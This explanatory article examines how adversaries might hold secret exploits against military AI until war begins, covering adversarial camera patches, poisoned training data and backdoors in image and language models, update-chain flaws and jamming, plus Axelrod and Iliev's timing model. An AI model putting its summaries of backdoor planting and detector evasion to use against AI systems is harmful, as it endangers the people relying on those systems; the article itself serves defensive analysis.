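# Exploits held in reserve and the risk that military AI fails when war begins

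## What a held-back exploit is and why the start of a war matters

A held-back exploit is a way to make an opponent's system fail that an attacker keeps secret and unused until the stakes are high enough, typically until war. States have kept such exploits for decades, first against radars and later against computer networks. Armed forces now build trained AI models into drones, air defences and targeting software, and an opponent can study those models for weaknesses and keep what it finds secret. A force whose systems passed every peacetime trial might then lose much of its fighting power in the first hours of a war.

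In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a country buys 600 attack drones that recognise armoured vehicles by camera and fly the last stretch without a pilot. In trials over forest, farmland and snow, they pick out the right target 94% of the time. One drone crashes near the border during an exercise. The neighbouring state recovers it, studies its software and learns that a certain surface pattern makes the software mistake a tank for a farm lorry. The neighbour tells nobody, paints no vehicles and files the pattern with its war plans. Two years later it invades with the pattern painted on its tanks. The drones launch and navigate normally and show no faults, but they fly past the tanks. The neighbour has not jammed any radios or broken into any networks. The brigade that counted on the drones to stop the tanks has perhaps an hour to work out what is wrong.

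### Exploits, zero-days and learned behaviour

An exploit is a method of using a weakness in a system to make it fail or misbehave. The weakness can exist for years before anyone finds a way to exploit it. A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, or an exploit that uses such a flaw. The name refers to the zero days they have had to fix it. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) describes nations as accumulating stockpiles of zero-day exploits for future use against selected targets.

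Exploits are worth holding in reserve because using one reveals it, and the victim can then close the weakness. This property is called use-and-lose. Axelrod and Iliev built their mathematical model of timing on the assumption that a resource used once will probably not be available again because the adversary adapts. Axelrod (2021) later described the owner's choice as striking as soon as possible, before the other side fixes the weakness, or waiting for an event important enough to yield the maximum benefit. In the invented case, the neighbour's pattern works for one morning, or perhaps a week, until somebody reviews the drone footage.

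That repair would look quite different from an ordinary software patch. Suppose a radio crashes whenever a message exceeds a certain length because its code fails to check the length. Finding the flaw may take years, but the correction is usually short and the reason it works is plain. Engineers build a drone's recogniser by gathering images, labelling what each one shows, and running a procedure that adjusts a great many numbers inside the model in small steps, each bringing the model's answers a little closer to the labels. They stop when the answers are good enough on images they had set aside. The finished model is that set of numbers, with no line of code that defines what a tank looks like.

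NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a working example, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian attack drone. Its neural network (a model of this kind) draws on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, other vehicles and flying objects. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says such systems compare camera images with examples loaded beforehand, without understanding the situation as an operator does. The comparison is a loose description of a neural network, which normally stores numbers fitted to the examples rather than the examples themselves. But the lack of understanding matters here. If the tanks in the footage nearly always stood on churned-up earth, the model may have learned churned earth as part of what a tank is. This would be a rule that nobody wrote and that nobody could confidently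 identify from the numbers.

A weakness in a trained model is a set of possible inputs on which it behaves differently from how its designers wanted. To repair it, engineers must collect new examples and retrain the model, then repeat the trials because retraining can change how the model behaves on other inputs. Often they learn which examples to collect only from the failure itself.

Such models have their own weaknesses, which attackers can exploit with adversarial inputs or backdoors. An adversarial input is a pattern, object or signal designed to make a trained model give a wrong output, such as the surface pattern in the invented case. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model or its software and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears. An adversarial input can work against a model that its makers built honestly, whereas a backdoor requires earlier access to the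 model, its training data or its supply chain. A model with a backdoor behaves correctly in every trial that happens not to contain the trigger. A drone also runs plenty of hand-written code for its radio, motors and updates, so it can have conventional zero-days as well.

### Malfunction, degradation and prepared failure

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on autonomous weapons, aims in part to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary, which Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes, lists many causes of failure, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, spoofing (the sending of false signals), decoys, cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A single list may be enough for a general safety policy, but someone planning a first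 battle needs to separate the causes, because they differ in who, if anyone, chooses when the failure happens.

An ordinary malfunction happens by accident, for example because a connector works loose, a programmer makes a mistake or a database is out of date. If 2% of the 600 drones in the invented example fail this way on each sortie, the staff should expect to lose about 12, scattered across the front, and can launch a few extra to make up for it. Malfunctions can still be terrible. The US strike of 28 February 2026 on a primary school in Minab, Iran, killed over 170 people, most of them children. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) relays a preliminary American assessment that intelligence maps had failed to show the building's conversion from military to civilian use; whether AI contributed remains unclear. Nobody in Iran arranged that error or could have chosen when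 it would happen.

Recognition can also get worse when conditions differ from the training data. In the invented fleet, smoke, low winter light or a vehicle type missing from that data might cut recognition from 94 in 100 to 70. Unlike loose connectors, this affects many drones at once. But an enemy can't choose when the weather will cause it. It can only wait for fog, which also impairs its own cameras.

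An attacker who holds an exploit in reserve chooses when and where the system fails. The attacker can also keep the exploit out of every trial record by leaving it unused, so a long run of good trials provides a fair amount of evidence about malfunctions, some about degradation and very little about held-back exploits. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, similarly told the 80,000 Hours podcast that systems may work well in testing, but "we don't know what the enemy is going to do."

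Degradation and preparation overlap more than this sorting suggests. Many prepared failures probably begin as degradation. An enemy discovers which unfamiliar condition defeats the recogniser, then works out how to produce it on demand. In the first hour, an operator may be unable to tell any of these failures apart, because in each case the screen shows drones missing tanks. The distinction matters earlier, when the staff decides how many drones to count on. A margin of spare drones covers malfunctions but gives little protection against an enemy who can make the spares miss too.

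### Why the owner would wait for the first day

Axelrod's formula, to wait until the stakes are really important, is one reason to save an exploit for the start of a major war. Few events matter more to a state, so an exploit that can be used only once helps its owner more at that point than in a border incident or a show of force.

The victim is also least adapted when a war begins. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their equipment over years of fighting. UNN names electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy in drones, because jamming cut the link between pilot and drone and engineers responded by enabling the drone to finish the flight alone. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by the weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe, examples of the Russian V2U drone recovered in late 2025 no longer carried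 the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator's control. After several such rounds of adaptation, many of the obvious weaknesses in a force's equipment have been fixed because an enemy exploited them. A force at peace has not had its weaknesses exposed in this way, and it will use some of its equipment against an enemy for the first time on the first day of a war. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, first used its low-cost one-way attack drones in combat in the opening hours of the Iran war.

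For the same reason, performance figures from Ukraine are a poor guide to how well systems will work in another army's first battle. They were measured after both sides had spent a long time countering each other's systems and had revealed many of their capabilities.

The start of a war also matters because strikes can come fastest then. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran war, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the first day was roughly three times as busy as the average. If a defender's recognisers fail for the first 24 hours and then recover, the failure does more harm than losing one average day out of 38, because air defences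 and headquarters lost that early are missing for the rest of the war.

This argument is about incentives, and part of it comes from Axelrod and Iliev, who wrote about computer networks three years before the Pentagon founded its main programme for military AI. Waiting is also risky, because a routine update can make an exploit useless even if the victim never suspected it existed. The incentives make it plausible that a state would hold exploits in reserve for the first day of a war, but they do not establish that any particular state does.

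### What armed forces now use in combat

The most widespread combat use of AI in drones appears to be guidance over the last few hundred metres to the target. NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis drone, which a pilot flies to the area before selecting a target; the onboard computer then takes over for up to 500 metres. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), citing CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance raised the hit rate to 70 to 80 percent, from 10 to 20 percent before. One or two drones often do the work of eight or nine. The average target recognition range has grown from 300 metres to a kilometre.

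AI-enhanced drones are still a small share of the total. Ukraine bought 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the roughly two million drones its industry made that year. McAuliffe finds no reliable current count but judges that they remain a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. The share could rise quickly, because an army that already fights mainly with drones can add a recogniser to them cheaply. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov that drones of every kind now make 95 percent of battlefield strikes, and The Decoder puts the price of a mass-produced guidance module at $50 to $100.

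Sources disagree about whether weapons used in Ukraine choose their own targets. CSIS, as The Decoder reports it, found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield there. McAuliffe describes the V2U as configured to select and attack targets without an operator after launch. In OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*, the American analyst Rob Lee says that some Russian AI drones act entirely autonomously and that their target recognition produces many false positives. Sources also disagree about a drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) states that the wreckage showed the drone had chosen its own target. In McAuliffe's account, human operators chose the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point. Her version claims less and is the safer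 one to plan on. In both accounts, software made the last visual judgement, which is the step an adversarial input would act on.

Defences also rely on automation, some of it much older. Scharre dates automated air and missile defence to at least the 1980s. US warships have a mode that, once the crew activates it, detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without further orders. Forces have seldom used these modes in conflict, so a heavy opening salvo could be the first serious test of a given ship's system. The Decoder reports that Ukraine's Zvook network, a newer system, detects drones by sound up to 4.8 kilometres away and covers about 20,000 square kilometres.

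Further back from the front, AI helps to decide what to hit. The US Maven Smart System marks possible targets in live satellite and drone video, merges them with other intelligence (179 data sources at Central Command in 2024) and ranks the aircraft or other units that could strike each one. CSIS cites an assessment in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven gives commanders a prioritised list but fires nothing itself, Tech Brew notes. NATO bought a version in 2025. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that outsiders cannot tell exactly how or how much the United States used it against Iran. Human officers are supposed to review every target, but Klare reports that observers worry the review becomes a formality when people trust the machine and have little time.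 If so, the reviewer would be a weak safeguard against an enemy who had learned to mislead the software. Maven's language functions had also depended on one company's model, Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, has called that being "single-threaded on one vendor" and says it will not happen again.

Few commanders will give these systems up, because they raise hit rates from 10 or 20 percent to 70 or 80, and the manual alternative may not work at all under heavy jamming. The open question is how much of an opening battle should depend on systems whose worst weakness may be known only to the enemy.

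## Listing what an adversary could be holding against a given system

Only the enemy knows which exploits it holds, but the staff can list the places where an exploit could work. For each one, they can ask what the enemy would need, what the drone's operators would notice and how long a repair would take.

Each of the 600 drones in the invented fleet has one daylight camera, a satellite-navigation receiver, a radio link to its operator and a small computer that runs the recogniser. The manufacturer took a base model, which is a general image model that anyone can download, and fine-tuned it by training it further on its own labelled pictures of tanks and lorries. Every two months it issues a new version, which soldiers load from a laptop. An enemy could target what the camera sees, what the model has learned, the ordinary software around the model, or the signals and data that reach the drone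 from outside.

### What the enemy can learn in peacetime

Much of what an enemy needs to know about this drone is free or for sale. It can download the base model, and it can buy the camera and navigation receiver if the same suppliers also serve civilian drone makers. If the manufacturer exports the drone, the enemy could get a complete one through a single careless customer. Drones also get lost in exercises, as one of the 600 did, and in wartime both sides collect wreckage, as happened with the V2U. Listening posts across a border can record the radio link during an exercise.

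An adversary can also steal a copy of the model. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, notes that attackers may never need to obtain a drone if they can break into the company that designs it. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks*, describe a slower method that requires no copy of the model, in which an enemy sends out different types of vehicle and watches which ones the system reacts to.

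The downloadable base model probably helps the enemy most. Fine-tuning usually adjusts a model without rebuilding it, so the finished recogniser is likely to keep many of the base model's blind spots. The enemy can fine-tune the same base model on photographs of its own tanks, which it has a better supply of than anyone, to get a close approximation of the drone's recogniser. It can then test thousands of patterns on that copy indoors. The drone's owner cannot notice this testing because it doesn't involve a real drone.

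An attacker's copy of a model need not be very close to the original. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND Corporation report on the risk to Pentagon systems, measured how much an attack improves when the attacker knows more about the model. The researchers trained a simple image classifier that was right 73 percent of the time and attacked it with five different levels of knowledge. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the design nor the training data, and had to train a copy on other pictures, still cut it to 18 percent. Blurring the copy's training pictures, to imitate a different camera, weakened the attack by only 2 percentage points.

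This was a small experiment with digitally altered pictures, and the report warns that results will vary by case. It recommends that the Pentagon guard the details of its models, but secrecy looks like weak protection on these numbers. Holding spare models in reserve, to swap in after a leak, did no better. Splitting the training data three ways made each spare weaker, and its accuracy fell to 10–12 percent under the attack that had left the single model at 18 percent.

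### Adversarial inputs and the dispute over whether they work outdoors

Waltzman and Szayna (2019) stressed in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* that an enemy can use an adversarial input without any access to the drone, by changing only what its camera sees. They cite an experiment in which just rotating a revolver in a scene made a vision system identify it as a mousetrap. The enemy needs some knowledge of the model beforehand, but it already has the control it needs over the surface of its own vehicles.

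Sceptics doubt that adversarial patterns work outside a laboratory. An attacker can edit an image directly on a computer, but outdoors the pattern still has to work when it is printed, lit by the sun and captured through the drone camera's optics, from an angle the attacker can't choose.

The RAND team tested this with a Jeep, a drone and printed patches, on land with dense foliage and open desert, and gave the attacker full knowledge of three detectors. In computer tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In flight tests, they confused the detectors only below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding from a distant surveillance aircraft might take patches the size of football fields, and that older ways of hiding are often cheaper and more effective.

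They also calculated how a patch would perform on a moving vehicle. Even if it fooled the detector 99 percent of the time, the detector would still identify the vehicle in one video frame out of 100, or once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, and software could build a track from those detections. This assumes the correct frames are evenly spaced, but a pattern that fails only at certain angles might instead produce a burst of correct frames followed by a long gap.

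Attackers did somewhat better in newer outdoor tests. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put poster-sized printed patches on car roofs and filmed them from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60. At 40 metres, the patches cut the detector's average confidence that it was seeing a vehicle to between 20 and 34 percent of the normal level. At 60 metres, confidence fell to 21 percent of normal in one test in shade, but only to 75 percent in another in direct sun. Strips laid on the ground around the car lowered confidence most in the computer tests but did worse than roof patches outdoors.

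Woo and Lee also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector. In their computer tests, a random pattern on the roof, not designed to fool the detector, cut its accuracy score from 56 percent to 20 percent, while the designed patch cut it to 6 percent. Much of the loss seems to come simply from covering the roof.

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked complete drones that automatically follow a person, rather than detectors alone. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracking software register the person as moving away, so the drone flew closer. The attack worked on three commercial models, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without inside knowledge of their software, and the demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. The study concentrated on tracking within 20 metres. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian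 Detection Models* (2026) tested patches that people wear and reports high success across a range of distances and angles, with 20 trials at each combination.

None of these experiments involved a military recogniser in combat. Public evidence of that kind is scarce, which is partly why DARPA set up SABER, a programme to attack the Pentagon's own battlefield AI in realistic conditions.

Unlike the surveillance aircraft in RAND's scenario, an attack drone flies right up to its target. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone attacking a tank has a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view. At 500 metres, a patch 1.2 metres wide covers about 4 pixels, too few to show a pattern. At 50 metres it covers about 40, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second is then two and a half seconds from impact and may hit the tank even if the pattern causes its software to misidentify it. Paint along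 a seven-metre hull would cover about 23 pixels at 500 metres, which might be enough to spoil the original choice of target. The main argument against this threat is RAND's judgement that patterned camouflage paint is infeasible for a mobile vehicle, but that judgement rested on much greater distances and only partly applies to this drone. Nobody has shown the attack in the field, so whether it would work remains an open question.

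RAND recommends combining different sensors and comparing images at several scales, since a pattern designed for one sensor or scale is unlikely to work on all of them. The notional drone has only a daylight camera and no such check, so a second kind of sensor would help.

If the enemy does use a pattern, someone who thinks to look for the cause may find it in the drone footage. Zhang and colleagues expect that how long discovery takes will depend on luck and on how often people spot-check the system. After that, they expect a remedy to take days to weeks to develop and the software to take hours to send out. Their radar experiment suggests that retraining can work well. Small metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a radar-image detector's score from 57 percent to 32, and retraining brought it back to 56.

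Lohn, who also co-wrote the RAND report, had written two years earlier that such weaknesses often can't be patched the way flaws in ordinary software can, because even the best-trained models have "a seemingly infinite supply" of them. The two positions are compatible, because retraining can protect a model against the pattern the enemy has just used, but an enemy that prepared ten patterns may still have nine that work.

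### Poisoned training data and planted backdoors

Poisoning affects the model earlier, while it is being trained. The attacker gets altered examples into the training data, and the model learns a false rule from them just as it learns the true ones. If the false rule applies only when a chosen trigger appears, the attacker has planted a backdoor.

The difficult part of poisoning a model is normally getting bad examples into someone else's training data. This is easier with a recogniser of enemy tanks, because the enemy decides what its tanks look like. Starck and colleagues imagine a state that paints a red star on every armoured vehicle it expects foreign cameras to photograph. The recogniser learns to associate red stars with enemy vehicles, and when war begins the state sends the vehicles out without them. The state doesn't have to break into any system, and the recogniser would still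 perform excellently in trials that use pictures from the same period.

The best evidence on how much poisoned data an attacker needs comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind up to that time, run by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish when a certain keyword appeared.

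They then measured how much the keyword increased perplexity, a measure of how random the model's text was. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked in models of every size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack. In this experiment, success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on the percentage. The researchers saw the same pattern in a smaller set of fine-tuning experiments, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

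The team did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the finished model. A drone's recogniser learns from labelled images, so the figure of 250 documents can't be assumed to apply to it. The finding bears more directly on the language functions in a headquarters system such as Maven.

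Later studies have found different answers to whether further training removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a clean later stage of training switched off a backdoor from an earlier stage. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that planted behaviour survived a full course of later training on clean data, and that tests on clean inputs did not reveal it. For image models, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that is hidden in a published base model until fine-tuning activates it. The drone's manufacturer therefore can't assume that its own fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from a model it downloaded.

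The enemy has to plant a backdoor well before the war. When it is used, it looks much like an adversarial input, and reviewers may struggle to tell which feature of the scene triggered it. Repair could take weeks if engineers know which data were bad. It is more likely to take months if the backdoor is in the base model, because the manufacturer then has to choose another model, fine-tune it and repeat the trials.

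### Conventional flaws in the software and the update chain

The recogniser runs alongside ordinary programs that decode radio messages, control the motors, store maps and install updates. An enemy who controls the drone's computer has little need to put patterns on its tanks to fool the recogniser. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) judges that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically designed inputs, if the attacker already has access. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

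The update sent every two months needs the closest look because all 600 drones accept the same file from the manufacturer. An enemy who can alter that file can reach the whole fleet without going near a drone. A digital signature lets each drone check that the file came from the manufacturer. This protects against tampering in transit, but not against an enemy inside the manufacturer's network who changes the file before it is signed. An enemy could also get in through the soldiers' laptop or any flaw it can exploit by radio.

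How noticeable an exploit is when used depends on what the enemy wants it to do. Operators would easily notice a fleet that freezes on the launch rails, but they might mistake a small steering error for bad luck. Programmers can often correct a simple flaw within hours or days of finding it. The repair takes much longer when staff suspect the update chain itself, because they can't trust it to deliver the fix. If technicians had to reload 600 drones by hand from a known clean copy, at a hypothetical 20 minutes each, the work would take 200 hours of labor. Ten technicians would need 20 hours without a break, and the opening battle might be over by then.

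### Attacks on links, navigation and outside data

A drone's radio and navigation receivers have to accept signals from outside, and satellite signals are very weak by the time they arrive. An enemy can drown out the signals with a jammer or imitate them with a spoofer. It needs transmitters within range and a good knowledge of the signals, which it can gather from exercises or from a captured receiver.

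Every army expects jamming, but an enemy can keep a particular method secret, such as a jamming signal tailored to the way the system's radio changes frequency, or false navigation signals good enough to pass its receiver's checks. The enemy can develop either one in a shielded room without ever transmitting it where others could record it.

Jamming is obvious within seconds because the operator loses the picture or the drone reports that it has no position. Spoofing is harder to notice because the drone reports a wrong position with no sign of error. Altered maps or target lists are harder still to notice, since every part of the drone works correctly but on false information. To alter them, the enemy needs access to the database or a way to feed it false reports. The Minab school strike, reportedly the result of outdated maps, shows how much damage wrong data can do even without enemy tampering.

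If the radio can be reprogrammed, new settings may defeat a jamming method within hours or days. If the fix requires a different antenna or receiver, refitting the fleet may take months. Letting the drone finish its flight on its own reduces its dependence on the radio, but it still has to find the right area.

An enemy can also combine exploits from different classes. If it holds a pattern that fools the recogniser, it has good reason to jam the radio first, because jamming cuts off the operator who might have noticed the mistake and forces the drone to rely on the recogniser. The staff should therefore consider the rows of their list in combination as well as one by one.

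The table lists what an adversary could be holding against this drone. Repair times start when someone identifies the cause. They are rough judgements, except for the retraining and software distribution figures, which follow RAND's estimates.

| Class of exploit | Access the enemy needs | What shows on use | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs to the camera | None to the drone; some knowledge of the model or its base model, and control over what the camera sees | Healthy drones ignore or misjudge targets; footage may show the pattern | Days to weeks to retrain, hours to send out; other patterns may still work |
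| Poisoned data or a planted backdoor | Influence over the base model, training pictures or a supplier, well before the war | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears, then wrong answers with no obvious cause | Weeks if engineers know the bad data; months if they must replace the base model |
| Flaws in software and the update chain | A way into the manufacturer's network or the loading laptop, or a flaw that a radio message can reach | Anything from no visible sign to a whole fleet that won't start | Hours to days for a simple flaw; longer if the update chain is suspect |
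| Attacks on links, navigation and data | Transmitters in range and knowledge of the signals; for maps and target lists, a way to alter or mislead the database | Jamming shows in seconds; false positions and altered data can look normal | Hours to days for new settings; months for new hardware; for data, as long as it takes to check the records |

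## Judging whether the holder would wait for war

An enemy that holds one of these exploits can use it in next year's border skirmish or save it for an invasion that may never come. If the defender's staff can reason through that choice as the enemy would, they can judge which exploits are likely to still be unused when a war begins.

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) analysed the same choice for double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. A double agent can pass the enemy true reports for years to build trust, but one big lie will probably end his usefulness, so his controllers have to choose when to tell it. Axelrod and Iliev later adapted the model to computer exploits. They wrote from the attacker's side, but noted that a defender can use the model to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker strikes.

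### How the model works

Each year the holder sees the stakes, s, which measure what using the exploit that year would gain, and decides whether to use it. For later years, it knows only how likely each level of stakes is. The holder uses the exploit when s is at least a threshold, T, and otherwise keeps it. G(T) is the average gain in the years when it uses the exploit. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die whose roll sets the year's stakes. A holder that acts only on a five or a six has T = 5 and G(T) = 5.5.

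Persistence, P, is the probability that an exploit still works a year later if the holder leaves it unused. Stealth, S, is the probability that it still works a year later if the holder uses it. Use-and-lose means that S is normally lower than P. Both depend on the victim as well as the exploit, since a vigilant victim finds and fixes more vulnerabilities. The discount factor, w, reflects a preference for gains now over gains later. With w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.

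V is what the exploit is worth to its holder under a given threshold. Write q for Pr(s ≥ T), the probability that a year's stakes reach the threshold. In such a year the holder gains G(T) on average and has a chance S of still owning a working exploit next year, which is worth wSV today. In any other year it gains nothing and has a chance P of keeping the exploit, worth wPV. Weighting the two kinds of year by their probabilities gives

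V = q[G(T) + wSV] + (1 − q)wPV

V appears on both sides because a holder whose exploit survives faces the same problem again next year. Moving every term with V to the left gives

V[1 − wP + qw(P − S)] = qG(T)

and dividing by the bracket gives Axelrod and Iliev's result:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)w(P − S)]

The holder's best threshold is the one that makes V largest. For the die, with w = 0.9 and stealth set at half of persistence, a holder whose exploit has a persistence of 0.1 should use it on any roll. At 0.9 it should wait for a three or more, and at 1.0 for a four or more. With persistence fixed at 0.8, however, the best threshold falls from three to one as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8, because a holder that can probably use the exploit again has less reason to save it.

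How long to wait also depends on how widely the stakes vary. Suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6. With persistence at 0.9, by the formula, the holder should wait for a five or a six, where before a three was enough. Low stealth, high persistence and very large stakes in rare years all favour waiting. A credit-card thief, whose stakes are much the same every day, should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev think international affairs are closer to the doubling die than to the ordinary one.

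### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the neighbour that found the pattern puts the chance of war at 3 percent in any year. Using the pattern would be worth 100 to it in a war and 5 in any other year, when it could use the pattern only in a smaller affair. Stealth is 0.1, because the drone footage would soon reveal the pattern, and w is 0.9. The neighbour's only sensible policies are to wait for war (T = 100) or to use the pattern at the first opportunity (T = 5).

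If persistence is 0.9, waiting is worth

0.03 × 100 / [(1 − 0.81) + 0.03 × 0.9 × 0.8] = 3 / 0.2116 ≈ 14.2

Under immediate use, q is 1 and the average gain is 0.03 × 100 + 0.97 × 5 = 7.85, so the value is

7.85 / [(1 − 0.81) + 0.9 × 0.8] = 7.85 / 0.91 ≈ 8.6

The neighbour should wait. If persistence is only 0.5, however, waiting is worth about 5.35, while immediate use is still worth 8.6 because persistence makes no difference to a holder that never waits. The two policies are worth the same at a persistence of about 0.74.

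Even with persistence at 0.9, the chance that the pattern still works when war comes is only 0.03 / (1 − 0.97 × 0.9), or about 24 percent. Waiting is the better policy only because a war is worth 20 times as much as anything else. The result is also sensitive to guesses that nobody can make precisely. If the yearly chance of war were below about 1.4 percent, or a peacetime use were worth more than about 10, the neighbour should use the pattern at once.

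The defender can lower persistence directly by retraining or changing its recogniser more often. If persistence falls below 0.74, a calculating enemy will use the pattern in a minor incident, where the defender loses little and learns a lot. But the defender can learn almost nothing from a quiet border about exploits with higher persistence. Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens while the stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod made a related point in 1979, that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large.

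The figure of 100 also applies only to some wars. Axelrod notes that the stakes depend on whether the surprise is relevant to the event, so a surprise about tanks is worth little in a conflict fought mainly in the air. The 3 percent should therefore be the chance of a war in which the neighbour's tanks would have to get past these drones.

### Stuxnet and the rare-earth cutoff

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to Stuxnet, the computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. They judged its persistence low because it relied on four zero-days. They judged its stealth fairly high because it sped up centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, while the control panel showed normal readings, and it escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were also high, since a delay to Iran's programme was worth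 most before Iran could build a weapon. All three factors favour early use in the model, and Stuxnet was apparently used early.

The four zero-days are relevant to AI exploits because an enemy may also need several of those to work together. If four exploits each have a persistence of 0.9 and fail independently, the probability that all four survive the year is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. That is below the break-even point in the worked example, although each exploit alone would be well above it. Similarly, a plan to jam the radio and fool the recogniser in the same attack is likely to stop working sooner than either exploit would alone.

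Axelrod and Iliev judged that China, by contrast, had acted too early in 2010. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97 percent of world exports of rare earths (metals that electronics and car makers need), stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and plants elsewhere to prevent a repeat. Before the cutoff they had been happy to close their own production and buy the cheaper Chinese supply, so the weakness might have lasted for years. Because the weakness had such high persistence and the cutoff had such low stealth, Axelrod and Iliev argue, China should have saved it for something more important than a trawler captain. They wrote this in 2014, and China used rare-earth export controls as leverage again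 in 2025, which suggests that the weakness was slower to close than they thought.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it. To explain why Chinese army hackers spied on American companies when little was at stake, Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected low persistence, or high stealth against careless targets. Either would explain the spying, but they inferred both from the spying itself. If a state can act too early, as they think China did, a defender can't count on its opponent to follow the best policy. The model is more useful for showing which exploits are worth keeping than for predicting what a particular government will do.

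### Stakes that change and a victim that responds

In the model, each year's stakes are a new roll of the die, independent of the year before. Real wars often follow a crisis, and a crisis raises the chance of war the next year. Axelrod and Iliev leave out this dependence between years, though they say it would matter over very short intervals. Axelrod showed in 1979 that a fixed threshold is the best rule for his basic model, but that it may not be the best when the situation in one period affects the next.

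In the worked example, the neighbour should normally use the pattern with a persistence of 0.5 at once. In a tense year, however, it expects a 30 percent chance of war next year, with the risk falling back to 3 percent after that. Using the pattern now, on something minor, is worth about 8.1, including the small chance that it still works next year. Keeping it for one more year is worth about 15.4, so even a short-lived exploit is worth holding in a crisis. A defender who assumes that the enemy would already have used such an exploit may therefore be wrong in the months before a war, even if that assumption holds in calm years.

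In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes are too poorly defined to use, because every situation counts as high-stakes in a heated political debate. They drop the stakes threshold and solve directly for the best launch date. Their model takes the gain from an attack, which changes over time, and subtracts the losses that follow discovery, such as the diplomatic damage after Germany learned that the United States had allegedly tapped Angela Merkel's phone.

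When the gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, they prove that the holder should attack immediately or never. (Their formula applies the risk of losing the exploit before launch only to the first gain, but correcting this doesn't change the rule.) This does not contradict Axelrod and Iliev, because the proof leaves out the rare, valuable event that makes waiting worthwhile.

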